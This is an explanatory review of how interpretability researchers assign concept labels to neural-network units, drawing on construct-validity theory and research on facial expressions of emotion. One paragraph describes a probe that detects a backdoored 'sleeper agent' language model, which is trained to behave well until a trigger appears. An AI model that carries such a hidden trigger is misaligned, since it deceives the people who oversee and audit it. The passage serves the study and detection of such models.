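# Interpretability vocabularies built on contested scientific constructs

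## What does it mean to say that a network has units for a concept?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what goes on inside trained neural networks. Engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, so they have to study the trained network to find out. In many of the field's findings, some part of a network's internal activity corresponds to a concept, such as the colour blue, the Golden Gate Bridge, anger or deception. A *unit* is any part of that activity to which researchers give a meaning. A method's *concept vocabulary* is the list of concepts it looks for or uses as labels.

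The claim that a network has a unit for anger is harder to interpret than the claim that it has one for the colour blue, because psychologists disagree about whether anger is a single thing, how to separate it from irritation or contempt, and how far a scowl is evidence of it. Those disputes carry over to the claim about the network. This matters in practice because researchers hope to use such units to audit AI systems, and an auditor who sees a "desperation" unit activate needs to know what it responds to.

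### Units and how researchers find them

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers called *activations*. A language model, which predicts text piece by piece, produces a separate list, often thousands of numbers long, for each word or word fragment at every layer. In "The sky is blue", the word "blue" has one list after the first layer, another after the second, and so on.

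A *neuron* is one position in such a list. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an ideal case in which a neuron's value is large whenever the model reads the word "blue" and near zero otherwise, and changing that value shifts the output towards or away from blue things. Few neurons behave this way. Many respond strongly to several concepts with no obvious connection, so researchers have turned to *directions*. A direction combines many positions by giving each a fixed weight, and its reading is the sum of the activations multiplied by their weights. If the activations are (2, 0, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8), the reading is 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. In a well-known example, researchers average the activations over requests that a model refuses and subtract the average over requests that it grants. The difference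 is a direction whose reading tends to be high when the model refuses.

A *probe* is a simple function, usually linear, that reads a labelled property from activations. The researcher labels examples and fits the weights that best recover the labels. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues built a probe for a "sleeper agent", a language model deliberately trained to behave well until a trigger appears in its input. They used no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. Instead, they recorded the model's activations on questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and took the difference. Barez and colleagues report that this direction separated triggered from ordinary inputs with a score above 99 per cent, where guessing would score 50. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many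 directions would have separated them. The probe can detect triggered inputs, but its success does not show that the direction represents danger.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that takes in an activation list *h*, converts it into a much longer list *z* in which nearly every entry is zero, and rebuilds *h* from *z*. In the standard version, training makes the following sum as small as possible, on average over many activations:

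‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁

Here *D*(*z*) is the rebuilt activation, so the first term is the reconstruction error. The second term adds up the sizes of the entries in *z*, which penalises having many active entries, and *λ* sets the strength of that penalty. Each entry of *z* has its own direction in the original activations, called an *SAE feature*. Training can produce millions of these features, without names. To name one, a person or an automated pipeline gathers the inputs on which it is most active and looks for what they share. If the inputs all concern borzois, a breed of Russian hound, the feature is called a "borzoi detector".

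*Steering* means adding a direction to the activations to see how the network's behaviour changes. The researcher replaces *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *v* is the direction and *α* is its strength. For example, adding the refusal direction can make a model turn down requests that it would otherwise grant. Such tests matter because a probe can detect information in the activations that later layers never use. If steering changes the output as expected, the direction has some causal influence on behaviour, though adding it may also disturb other things.

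Researchers choose the concept at different stages when using probes and SAEs. Before training a probe, they have to decide that anger, for example, is a category, then collect examples and sort them. Whether or not they then find a direction for it, little in the procedure will reveal that two categories would have worked better than one. With an SAE, they choose the concept afterwards, when they study the examples that activate a feature most strongly and pick a word for it.

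Naming features after finding them partly avoids the disputes, since the categories come from the network and not from a psychologist's list. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable piece of information that need not have any natural human description, so an SAE may find a feature for which no language has a word. But a researcher who labels a feature "anger" is using the human category, and Barez and colleagues grant that such labels may reflect subjective choices. The number of features also depends partly on the experimenter's choices. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, discuss "feature splitting", in which different settings produce coarser or finer features with no principled way to choose between them. One SAE might have a single feature for anger, while another has separate features for indignation, spite and road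 rage.

Williams and colleagues also point out that the word "feature" is ambiguous. Researchers use it both for something inside the network, such as a direction, and for something outside it, such as a curve or a bridge. Philosophers call the inner item the *vehicle* of a representation and the outer one its *content*. Anyone with access to the model can check the vehicle, since a direction is only a list of weights, but a claim about its content needs a different kind of evidence.

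### Constructs and the evidence for them

Psychologists faced this problem long before interpretability researchers did. A *construct* is a theoretical quantity or category, such as intelligence or anxiety, that researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer from *indicators*, such as test answers or sweating palms. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a measurement as a measurement of the named construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic statement of the idea, and its main illustration is an everyday construct, proneness to anxiety.

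Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test X on which students' scores correlate .50 with how much their palms sweat when a teacher tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) This correlation can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation of what X measures. The claim that X measures proneness to anxiety is harder to support, because X might equally measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would sweat too. Cronbach and Meehl then add further results. X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, .55 with how much painful electric shocks impair his thinking, and .68 with an established anxiety questionnaire. Patients with a diagnosed anxiety state have the highest average score, and psychopathic personalities have the lowest. X also has almost no relation to social class, vocational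 aim or values, which is evidence against the ambition interpretation.

The evidence that a test measures a construct comes from a pattern of results, not any single one. Cronbach and Meehl called the system of expected relations a *nomological network* (from the Greek for "law", and unrelated to neural networks). It links the construct to other constructs and, at some points, to things that people can observe. A construct gets its meaning from its place in this system. Cronbach and Meehl accepted that psychologists therefore did not yet know precisely what anxiety was, because they knew only some of the laws involving it. They also saw that a failed prediction could mean that the test does not measure the construct, that the theory is wrong, or that the experiment was poor.

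Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, distinguished two kinds of evidence for a test's validity. *Convergent* evidence is agreement between measures of the same construct that use very different methods. *Discriminant* evidence is the absence of strong agreement with measures of other constructs. A test can lack either, and a lack of discriminant evidence is easier to overlook. Their classic example was a test of social intelligence. Three of its parts, on remembering names and faces, sense of humour and recognising mental states, correlated only .23 to .31 with one another. Each correlated at least as well, between .31 and .48, with the part of an ordinary mental-alertness test that used a similar task. The scores therefore gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate dimension.

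The method of measurement also affects results. In an older study of schoolchildren that Campbell and Fiske re-examined, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated .74 with their ratings of honesty, but only .13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. Evidently a large part of the .74 came from the way classmates rate one another. Probes that all rely on a single collection of labelled sentences also share a method, so similarities among their directions may come from the collection.

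AI research already has its own example of a failure of discriminant validity. Researchers had applied statistical models from psychology to language models' benchmark scores to try to extract underlying capabilities. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found that the dominant "capability" in such an analysis appeared to be a proxy for model size.

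The most common check on labels is *coder agreement*, which is how often independent coders give the same label to the same item. If two people sort a hundred photographs by emotion and put ninety in the same piles, they agree on 90 per cent, before any allowance for chance. Campbell and Fiske treated reliability and validity as two ends of a continuum, with reliability as agreement between maximally similar methods and validity as agreement between maximally different ones. Two coders who work from the same manual are about as similar as two methods can be. Their agreement shows that the labelling is repeatable, which is necessary, but it doesn't show what the labels measure.

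An interpretability researcher who borrows a category from psychology cannot assume that psychologists have validated it. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice on construct validation, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### Three ways to dispute a construct

A construct is *contested* when the scientists who study it disagree about whether it exists, where its boundaries lie or which signs indicate it. These disagreements often occur together, but they have different consequences for a unit said to represent the construct.

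The deepest question is whether the name picks out a real kind, whose members share something that lets scientists generalise from one to the next, or only a group of cases that people call by one word. The case for social intelligence as a real kind turned out to be weak. If anger is not a real kind either, a network may still have a unit for the *concept* of anger, since people have that concept and write about it constantly. It would then be a mistake to treat the unit as a detector of a natural state behind the word.

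People who accept that a construct exists can still disagree about what it includes. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who means by "aggressiveness" open assault on others, and a second who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. Language technology has a similar problem with coreference, where two expressions refer to the same thing, as "Robert" and "he" might. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, lists competing definitions of coreference among the reasons why results on standard tests often fail to generalise. A unit can fit one definition well and another badly, and a label alone does not show which definition the labellers used.

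Finally, people may agree about a thing and its limits but still doubt the usual signs of it. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as compulsively rigid, partly because the man leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. A psychologist looks for rigidity by checking whether the patient counts the dots in a test drawing. Neither sign is obviously the right standard for judging the other. When indicators are this weak, many of the examples a researcher uses to train a probe may be mislabeled, even if the concept is clearly defined.

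Better instructions to labellers can settle where a concept's boundary lies, at least by stipulation, but they cannot make cases that have little in common into a real kind, or make a poor indicator of the concept a good one.

### From a muscle movement to an emotional state

A label for an emotion in the face can pass from one claim to another without anyone noticing. Suppose a woman on a train lowers her brows and presses her lips together. In this example, the label passes through four links.

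The first link is the muscle movement. The Facial Action Coding System (FACS), a manual for describing faces, divides visible movement into numbered *action units* (AUs), each produced by one or more muscles. AU 4, for instance, is the lowering of the brows. The second link is a named configuration, a set of movements that some theory assigns to an emotion category and that a coder may label "anger expression". The third is an observer's inference, such as when the man in the opposite seat concludes that the woman is angry. The fourth is the woman's own emotional state, which may or may not be anger, since she could be lowering her brows to read small print in bad light.

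The word "anger" can apply to every step after the facial movement itself, and it can be right at one step and wrong at the next. A coder can correctly record AU 4, match the face to the manual's anger configuration, and predict that most passengers will call the woman angry, yet she may be perfectly calm.

*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* measured several of the links separately, using photographs of actors who had posed in response to detailed scenarios. One group rated how far each scenario evoked each of 13 emotion categories, and coders recorded the actors' facial movements. A second group rated the faces, both alone and with their scenarios. Only fear, happiness and surprise were associated with facial configurations that were even moderately consistent and specific, and the second group's inferences about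 the faces changed with the context. Since these were portrayals, the study is evidence of how people act out emotions and doesn't establish what the actors felt.

Psychologists also disagree about how an observer gets from a face to an emotion. On a common view, the observer matches the face to a stored template. Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, describe an alternative in which the observer first infers how the person is appraising the situation and only then arrives at a category. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, a study in northern Tanzania, found little evidence that people everywhere perceive the same emotions in the same faces. Its results fit the idea that observers draw on emotion knowledge learned from their culture. If so, an observer's label depends on the observer as well as the face. Many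 labelled photographs get their label from an observer or from the emotion the person was told to pose, and in neither case has anyone checked the person's actual state.

### The inference under test

A claim that a network represents a disputed construct usually rests, openly or not, on three steps:

1. A unit responds to items labelled L.
2. L tracks the construct C.
3. So the unit represents C.

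Interpretability researchers have good tools for the first step, linking a unit to a label L. They can test a probe on new examples and check that it does much better on the real labels than on randomly assigned ones, which guards against a probe that would fit anything. Steering can also strengthen this link, but it does little for the second step, linking the label to the construct. If a researcher pushes a model along its "anger" direction, somebody has to judge whether the text became angrier, and that judge normally applies the same label L, so the experiment doesn't test whether L captures the construct.

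Even if the first two steps hold, the third does not follow. Suppose that a unit's activity correlates .8 with the label and that the label correlates .6 with the construct. It is tempting to think that the unit must then have something to do with the construct. Write *a* and *b* for the two known correlations. The remaining one, between unit and construct, can lie anywhere in the range

*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

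which for .8 and .6 comes to .48 ± .48, or from 0 to .96. At the bottom of the range the unit has picked up exactly the part of the labelling that is unrelated to the construct, such as a manner of posing for the camera. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, describe a textual version of this. Researchers take the distance between two documents' embeddings (the lists of numbers by which a model represents them) and call it "novelty", although a large distance may reflect nothing more than a change of vocabulary. Their name for the practice is "measurement by renaming".

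At the top of the range, the unit tracks the construct better than the labels that led to it. Temperature offers a precedent in science. Cronbach and Meehl recall that the idea began with what felt hot or cold to the touch, and that people first trusted the mercury column because it roughly matched what they felt. They came to rely on it over touch because observers agreed on its readings, melting points came out nearly constant, and a theory of heat eventually explained why mercury expands. A unit that begins with fallible human labels could in principle improve on them in the same way, but showing this would require regularities that the labels alone do not provide. A high score against the labels cannot show it, because the score only measures agreement with them.

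How much evidence is needed to call something a unit for C therefore depends on what its discoverer means by C. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that one validates "only a principle for making inferences", not the test itself. The same unit may be a good guide to whether observers would call a face angry but a poor guide to whether the person is angry.

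## How well do facial movements indicate emotions?

How well lowered brows indicate anger depends on how often people lower their brows when they are angry and how often they do so when they are not. According to the *basic emotion view*, certain emotions evolved with their own characteristic expressions, so people make each of these faces often when they have the emotion and seldom when they don't. If that is right, a photograph of the face is a good proxy for the emotion, and a network that learns to recognise the face has also learned something about the emotion.

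### The case for universal expressions

The nineteenth-century French clinician Duchenne thought that people everywhere could make at least 60 distinct expressions, each for a specific emotion. Charles Darwin doubted the number but leaned heavily towards thinking that at least some expressions were common to all cultures, as Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game* recounts. From the 1970s the American psychologist Paul Ekman became known for a list of six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Critics sometimes attack a cruder theory than its defenders hold. The Paul Ekman Group points out that Darwin claimed universality only for a specific set of expressions he had observed.

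The modern view also allows for variation. Each emotion category has a typical set of facial movements, or *prototype*, but an angry person may leave one out or add another. Defenders of the view attribute larger departures to other causes, such as deliberate self-control or *display rules*, the social norms about which emotions to show. But the prototype must still appear often enough when people feel the emotion, and rarely enough when they don't, for an observer to infer the emotion with confidence.

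Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, the most thorough review of the evidence, took the following prototypes as their starting point.

| Category | Proposed action units | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 4, 5, 7, 23 | Low brows, raised upper lids, tight lower lids and lips |
| Disgust | 10 | Raised upper lip |
| Fear | 1, 2, 5, or 5, 20 | Raised upper lids, with raised brows or stretched lips |
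| Happiness | 6, 12 | Raised cheeks, lip corners pulled up |
| Sadness | 1, 4, 15, with 11 or 17 | Knitted brows with raised inner corners, lip corners pulled down |
| Surprise | 1, 2, 5, 26 | Raised brows and upper lids, dropped jaw |

In this literature, the anger face is called a "scowl" and the sadness face a "frown". Papers differ somewhat in which facial movements, or action units (AUs), they list for each emotion. For anger, one recent list has AUs 4 and 7 and another has AUs 4, 5, 17, 23 and 24, so they share only AU 4, the lowered brow.

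Ekman's best-known evidence came from the Fore of Papua New Guinea, whom he visited in the 1960s. People in New York and Tokyo might agree about which emotion a face shows because they watch the same films, but this was a much less likely explanation for agreement among Fore people with little exposure to Western culture. In a study that Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1971, 189 Fore adults and 130 children heard a short story about an emotional event and picked the matching face from a few photographs. Their choices agreed strongly with Ekman's predictions.

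He also ran the reverse test, asking Fore participants to show how their faces would look if they were the person in a story. 34 American students then watched videotapes of nine of them and chose among six emotion words, so guessing would have been right about 17 per cent of the time. The students picked the intended word for 73 per cent of the happy poses, 68 per cent of the sad, 51 per cent of the angry and 46 per cent of the disgusted, but did no better than chance on surprise (27 per cent) and fear (18 per cent).

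Both experiments concern what people read into a face or how they think it should look. To draw conclusions about what faces reveal, defenders of the view add the premise that expressions and the ability to read them evolved together as one signalling system. If so, widespread agreement among observers is indirect evidence that the signal exists.

### From a scowl to anger

Barrett and colleagues, five researchers from different theoretical traditions, asked whether an observer can infer a person's emotion from their face. They set four criteria. *Consistency*, which they call reliability, is how often people show the proposed facial configuration when they have the emotion. *Specificity* is how far the configuration is limited to that emotion. People might scowl when they are confused or have indigestion, for example, as well as when they are angry. *Generality* means that the pattern holds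 across studies, situations and populations. *Validity* requires evidence that the person really is in the emotional state, preferably evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

Barrett and colleagues counted rates of 70 to 90 per cent as strong support, 40 to 69 as moderate and 20 to 39 as weak. They adapted these cut-offs from a 1999 paper by Jonathan Haidt and Dacher Keltner. Keltner is a leading defender of the view that emotional expressions evolved.

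An example with invented numbers shows why consistency alone is not enough. Suppose that people scowl in 30 per cent of their angry moments and in 10 per cent of their other moments, and that they are angry 10 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 moments, 100 are angry, and 30 of those include a scowl. The remaining 900 include 90 scowls. There are 120 scowls altogether, so

P(anger | scowl) = 30 / (30 + 90) = 25 per cent.

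Suppose people are angry 10 per cent of the time, and scowl in 30 per cent of their angry moments and 10 per cent of their other moments. A scowl is then real evidence, because it raises the chance of anger from 10 per cent to 25, but an observer who called every scowling person angry would be wrong three times out of four. If people scowled in 80 per cent of their angry moments, the chance that a scowling person is angry would rise only to 47 per cent (80 of the 170 scowls in every 1,000 moments). It would rise to 77 per cent (30 of 39) if they instead kept the original 30 per cent rate when angry but scowled in just 1 per cent of their other moments. The chance also depends on the setting. In a quarrel where people are angry half the time, the original scowling rates give 75 per cent.

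Validity is the hardest criterion to meet, and Barrett and colleagues write that studies almost never address it. Researchers need to know whether a participant is angry without relying on the face, and there is no objective measure of this. Skin conductance, for instance, can rise, fall or stay the same in anger, and it also rises in other emotions. Most studies therefore rely on what participants say they feel, or on the experimenter's assumptions about what a stimulus evokes, such as fear of a snake. Agreement between faces and self-reports may reflect shared beliefs about emotion, while a weak correlation may come from poor self-reports rather than uninformative faces.

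### What people do with their faces

Barrett and colleagues draw on a 2018 meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols, which combined 76 studies with 4,487 participants. The proposed facial configuration and a measure of the emotion had an average correlation of .31, ranging from .06 to .45 across individual emotions. In studies that counted occurrences, people showed the proposed configuration in an average of 22 per cent of emotional episodes, ranging from 11 to 35 per cent. This is weak consistency on the scale Barrett and colleagues use.

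Specificity is largely unknown, because most studies do not report how often people make the face without having the emotion. Researchers therefore have no good measurement of the rate set at 10 per cent in the invented example, although this rate affects the answer most.

The individual cases that researchers have examined suggest that facial movements are poor indicators of emotion. Many psychologists regard the *Duchenne smile*, which combines AUs 6 and 12, as the mark of genuine happiness. Yet in one field study, only 8 of 55 winning judo fighters produced it, all while interacting with somebody. In a second study, 25 of 119 did. Engagement with the audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' own reports of happiness. Olympic medallists likewise smiled when they faced the crowd from the podium, but not while they waited behind it or turned towards a flag.

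Babies are useful for testing the basic emotion view because they cannot deliberately mask an expression. With adults, a defender of the view can answer that people manage their faces in public. In one study of one-year-olds, researchers held a child's arm down to provoke anger. Of the infants, 24 per cent made the movements proposed for anger, while 54 per cent made those proposed for surprise. When a masked stranger approached, 13 per cent made the movements proposed for fear and 37 per cent made those proposed for joy.

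These results depend on the assumption that restraint angers babies and a mask frightens them. Another experiment, with 11-month-olds in the United States, China and Japan, relied less on that assumption. Observers judged from the babies' bodies that a growling toy gorilla had frightened them and that arm restraint had angered them, but the babies made the same facial movements in both situations.

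Older children often express emotions in ways other than facial movements. In recordings of family life, children raised their voices in 42 per cent of anger situations and scowled in about 16 per cent, perhaps because a parent can ignore a scowl more easily than a shout.

Studies of people blind from birth have long been important to this debate because these people cannot have copied expressions by sight. The better-designed studies found that their spontaneous facial movements were much like those of sighted people. This suggests that people do not need to see expressions to develop a normal range of them, although blind people can learn about faces from conversation and instruction. The findings do not support the proposed prototypical expressions, because neither group produced them with more than weak consistency or used them specifically for one emotion.

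People do produce the prototypes when researchers ask them to pose. Students in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States heard short prompts such as "You have been insulted, and you are very angry about it" and posed the face they thought they would make. Their poses for anger, fear and surprise matched the proposed configurations with moderate to strong consistency. People evidently share ideas about what an angry face looks like, and a collection of posed photographs records these ideas, which are more uniform than people's actual behaviour.

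Newer work has not closed this gap. *From seeing to showing* (2026), a review of neuroscience research on how people produce expressions, found few studies that examined the question during actual emotional experience. It also reports that the same stimulus draws very different expressions from different people, and from one person on different occasions, and that people sometimes, for social reasons, show an expression that contradicts what they feel. When Barrett and colleagues wrote their review, nobody had recorded spontaneous facial movements during emotional events in a small, remote society, even though the evolutionary argument makes this the strongest test.

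### What observers infer

Studies of how observers judge faces seem at first to support the basic emotion view much better. A 2002 meta-analysis by Elfenbein and Ambady covered 87 experiments with more than 22,000 participants from over 20 cultures. Observers chose the expected emotion 72 to 93 per cent of the time for faces from their own culture and 58 to 88 per cent of the time for faces from other cultures, depending on the emotion.

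However, about 95 per cent of those experiments made participants choose from a short list of words or faces. Someone who sees a scowl and has to pick from six emotion words cannot answer "puzzled" or "determined". When researchers supplied stories about those states instead, participants readily matched the scowl to them. Participants can also choose by elimination. Until recently, happiness was usually the only pleasant option, so anyone who could tell pleasant from unpleasant would get the smile right.

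In a free-labelling study that Barrett and colleagues discuss, Srinivasan and Martinez (2018) asked speakers of several languages to name the emotion in each of 35 facial configurations, without giving them a list of words to choose from. For the faces closest to the six prototypical expressions, between about 25 and 49 per cent of answers were the expected word or a synonym. Participants linked 17 configurations with happiness, five with anger and one with disgust.

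Ekman objected to this method too, arguing that words capture much of the information in a face badly, that translation is difficult, and that researchers have no agreed way to decide which answers count as synonyms. These are fair points, but the first two apply just as much to lists of words. In *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research*, Adams and Weisbuch (2026) argue more broadly that researchers have tested theories of emotion almost entirely by asking for labels. According to these theories, expressions serve a purpose by changing what other people do, yet researchers have rarely measured what observers do in response.

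The results from small-scale societies also depend on the method. Until 2008, the claim that people everywhere recognise the six emotions rested largely on three articles about four samples, all from the South Pacific. About ten experiments since then have had more mixed results. Among the Dioula of Burkina Faso, participants matched faces and words better than chance, though only weakly for anger and fear. The Hadza chose the expected face for a story only when they could tell it from the alternative by how pleasant it looked. When they labelled faces freely, they were fairly consistent in calling scowls angry (65 per cent), but the label was not specific to scowls, because they often used the same word for frowning, nose-wrinkled and gasping faces.

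Some observers may not look for emotions in faces. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea read the wide-eyed, gasping "fear" face as a threat to attack. Himba and Hadza participants often described faces as actions, such as "looking". Richard Sorenson, who worked with Ekman on the early studies, reported that when participants gave this kind of answer, the researchers asked them for an emotion term instead. The early experiments could therefore hardly have shown whether participants usually understood faces by naming inner states.

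Barrett and colleagues concluded that people make the facial movements proposed for an emotion more often than chance would predict when they feel that emotion. But they found that the movements were not consistent or specific enough across people, situations and cultures to diagnose an emotional state. They also found that observers did not infer emotions from the movements reliably enough to support the usual claims. They recommended describing the movement itself, such as a scowl, rather than calling it an "expression of anger". They thought the meaning of a movement likely depends heavily on context, and did not conclude that faces are uninformative.

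### A test with professional actors

If context matters that much, a one-sentence prompt about an insult is a poor way to find out how people portray anger. The actors in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* had more detailed scenarios. In one, a biker comes out of a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues got the scenarios and photographs from two books by the photographer Howard Schatz. They used 604 of the 731 photographs, which showed 155 actors, and excluded those they could not code because a hand covered the face or the head was tilted too far.

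They recruited 839 people online to rate the scenarios on the 13 emotion categories, and their three coders reached a median agreement of 0.71 on the action units. To compare two faces, Le Mau and colleagues used a *match score*:

*m* = 2 × (number of action units the faces share) / (total number of action units in both faces)

A score of 1 means identical sets of movements, and 0 means no overlap. Suppose an actor shows AUs 4, 7 and 25. The proposed anger face has AUs 4, 5, 7 and 23. The two share AUs 4 and 7, so the score is 2 × 2 / (3 + 4), or 0.57. The researchers treated scores from 0.4 up to 0.7 as moderate consistency.

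In one analysis, an algorithm grouped scenarios with similar ratings, and the researchers measured how alike the actors' faces were within each group. They tried every possible number of groups and kept the solution with the highest median match score, which was 0.4. It had 80 groups, 34 of which scored at least 0.4.

If each emotion had its own facial expression, the clusters should have closely matched the 13 categories and their prototypes. One cluster resembled the proposed fear face and another resembled a mixture of fear and surprise, but most of the others overlapped loosely with several prototypes. In one cluster, the actors typically raised their cheeks, tightened their lids and pulled up the corners of their mouths, a combination usually listed for happiness and amusement. But the scenarios that prompted these smiles evoked happiness, interest, pride and surprise.

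Le Mau and colleagues also report that the faces in many clusters were more consistent than those in the 13 standard categories. This is weaker evidence than the failure to recover the prototypes, because ten of the 12 most consistent clusters contained only two to four photographs and the researchers had chosen the number of clusters that made the scores highest.

In a second analysis, the researchers assigned each scenario to the standard emotion category with the highest rating, then compared the actor's face with the prototype for that emotion. The median match score was 0.50 for happiness and 0.44 for both fear and surprise. Awe scored 0.63, but only two photographs fell into that category. The other nine categories scored below 0.4, although for four of them, including pride and shame, the researchers had to estimate head or eye movements that they could not code from still photographs.

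Le Mau and colleagues measured specificity as the share of poses matching an emotion's prototype that came from scenarios for that emotion. This is already an inference from face to emotion, so the result depends on how common each emotion is in the books. Anger scored highest, at 0.52, but its match score was low. Only fear, happiness and surprise were moderate on both measures.

The probability that a scowl indicates anger depends on how common anger is among the scenarios. Actors scowled in about 30 per cent of the 128 anger scenarios, or about 38, and these made up about half of all scowls. The other 476 scenarios therefore had roughly 38 scowls as well, a rate of 8 per cent. If the same rates applied where people are angry 10 per cent of the time, a scowl would indicate anger with a probability of about 29 per cent, not 50. This is close to the invented example, though it concerns actors'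 choices and not feelings.

Facial poses did not indicate emotions more reliably when the emotions were stronger. When the researchers kept only the 444 most intense scenarios, consistency hardly changed and specificity fell sharply, with the average share of matching poses that came from the wrong emotion rising from 58 to 77 per cent. Proponents of the basic emotion view would expect the opposite. However, the intense scenarios also evoked more emotions at once, so some of those faces may have expressed a blend of emotions.

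Le Mau and colleagues also measured how much context influenced observers. Ratings of a face shown with its scenario had a median correlation of .84 with ratings of the scenario alone and .66 with ratings of the face alone. The face also affected ratings, but the scenario had more influence for every category except anger. One reason may be that ratings made in words are easier to base on a verbal description than on a face, and some scenarios included terms such as "angry".

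Outside the laboratory, an observer can usually see the context as well as the face. In *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception*, Steward, Mewton and colleagues (2025) give the example of a child who sees a parent react to a spider. The child can use the parent's posture, or the spider itself, to interpret the parent's face. Labellers who see only a cropped photograph have to imagine these clues or do without them.

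### More categories and millions of videos

Dacher Keltner, the psychologist Alan Cowen and their colleagues argue that researchers who study six emotions and six stock poses are asking the wrong question. They hold that people distinguish 20 or more kinds of emotion, which shade into one another without sharp boundaries, and express them with the voice, head and body as well as the face. If so, we should expect the six words and six faces to match only loosely. The 17 facial configurations that people call "happiness" might show that happiness has no single expression, or that the word covers amusement, pride, awe and other emotions that have their own expressions.

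Barrett and colleagues replied that researchers had done too few studies of the additional categories to judge their consistency or specificity. That literature has since grown. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) analysed 45,231 facial reactions, mostly from North America, Europe and Japan, to 2,185 evocative videos, alongside participants' reports of what they felt. The reports varied along 21 dimensions, and facial movements predicted at least 12 of them. Because it used reactions rather than poses, the study offers better evidence than most that faces carry detailed information about experience. It also found very large individual differences in experience, and a dimension can be predictable across thousands of people even if any one face remains ambiguous.

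In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 5,833 participants in six countries to imitate the faces in 4,659 photographs and rate them for 48 emotions and mental states in their own language. Using only the facial movements, a neural network recovered 28 dimensions in the meanings people gave them. Observers therefore see much more in a face than six categories, but the study does not show that the people in the original photographs felt what the raters saw.

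In the largest study, *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen and Keltner (2020) worked with researchers at Google to study the contexts of facial expressions in six million public videos from 144 countries. One neural network assigned facial expressions to 16 categories, such as awe, pain and triumph, and others identified the context, such as a wedding or a sporting event. "Triumph" faces were more common at sporting events, "awe" faces with fireworks and "amusement" faces with practical jokes. *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021) reports that the 12 world regions shared 70 per cent of these associations, and that neighbouring regions were generally more alike than distant ones.

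The expression network learned its categories from English-speaking raters in India, who labelled 186,744 short clips. The researchers gave them no training, examples or definitions because they wanted an ordinary viewer's impression. In Scientific American, Lisa Feldman Barrett objected that a model trained this way can absorb its raters' beliefs. The raters all came from one culture, and they had to choose emotion words such as "anger" where they might have used descriptions such as "scowl".

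The objection undermines the names more than the pattern. The raters watched whole clips and could have called a face "triumph" partly because they saw a stadium. But the expression network received only the face, and it still gave that label more often at sporting events across the world. The researchers also repeated the analysis on three million other videos, taking contexts from titles and descriptions alone so that faces could not affect the context labels, and found a similar but slightly weaker pattern. Unless the expression network was using some other cue in the face region, such as sports gear, facial movements do vary with context in similar ways across much of the world. These results don't show that the movements called "triumph" express triumph, and Cowen does not claim that they do. He told Scientific American that "we don't know what somebody's feeling based on their facial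 muscle movements".

The two camps therefore disagree less about how well faces indicate emotions than the tone of the debate suggests. They disagree mainly about why facial movements vary when people feel the same emotion. Defenders of evolved expressions attribute the variation to finer categories of emotion, blends of emotions, and social pressures that alter an underlying signal. Their critics think that people fit their movements to the situation and that there is no standard signal underneath. On either account, an observer with only a photograph would be about equally uncertain what the person feels.

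An emotion such as anger could be a real kind even if a facial movement such as a scowl is a poor guide to it. Some researchers once held that an emotion counted as evolved only if it had a universal, recognisable expression. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* (2026) rejects this test, on the grounds that natural selection favours showing an emotion only when the advantages outweigh the disadvantages. Jealousy, envy and regret seem to have no distinctive facial expression, but the paper does not treat this as a reason to deny that they evolved.

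## What does agreement between coders establish?

Researchers need coders to decide which faces show a scowl when they count how often angry people scowl, and to label faces or sentences "anger" or "joy" when they train a network or a probe on emotions. They usually check these labels by measuring how well the coders agree, but agreement can show only that the labelling is repeatable. Checking whether the labels are also correct is easier for a movement, such as a scowl, than for an emotion.

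### Coding movements without naming emotions

*Automated Face Analysis for Affective Computing* (Cohn and De la Torre, 2014) distinguishes judging the message of a face from describing its signs. An observer who judges the message infers a state, such as anger, while one who describes signs records only what the face does, so that researchers can investigate its relation to emotion separately. FACS, which Ekman and Friesen published in 1978, is the most widely used system for describing signs.

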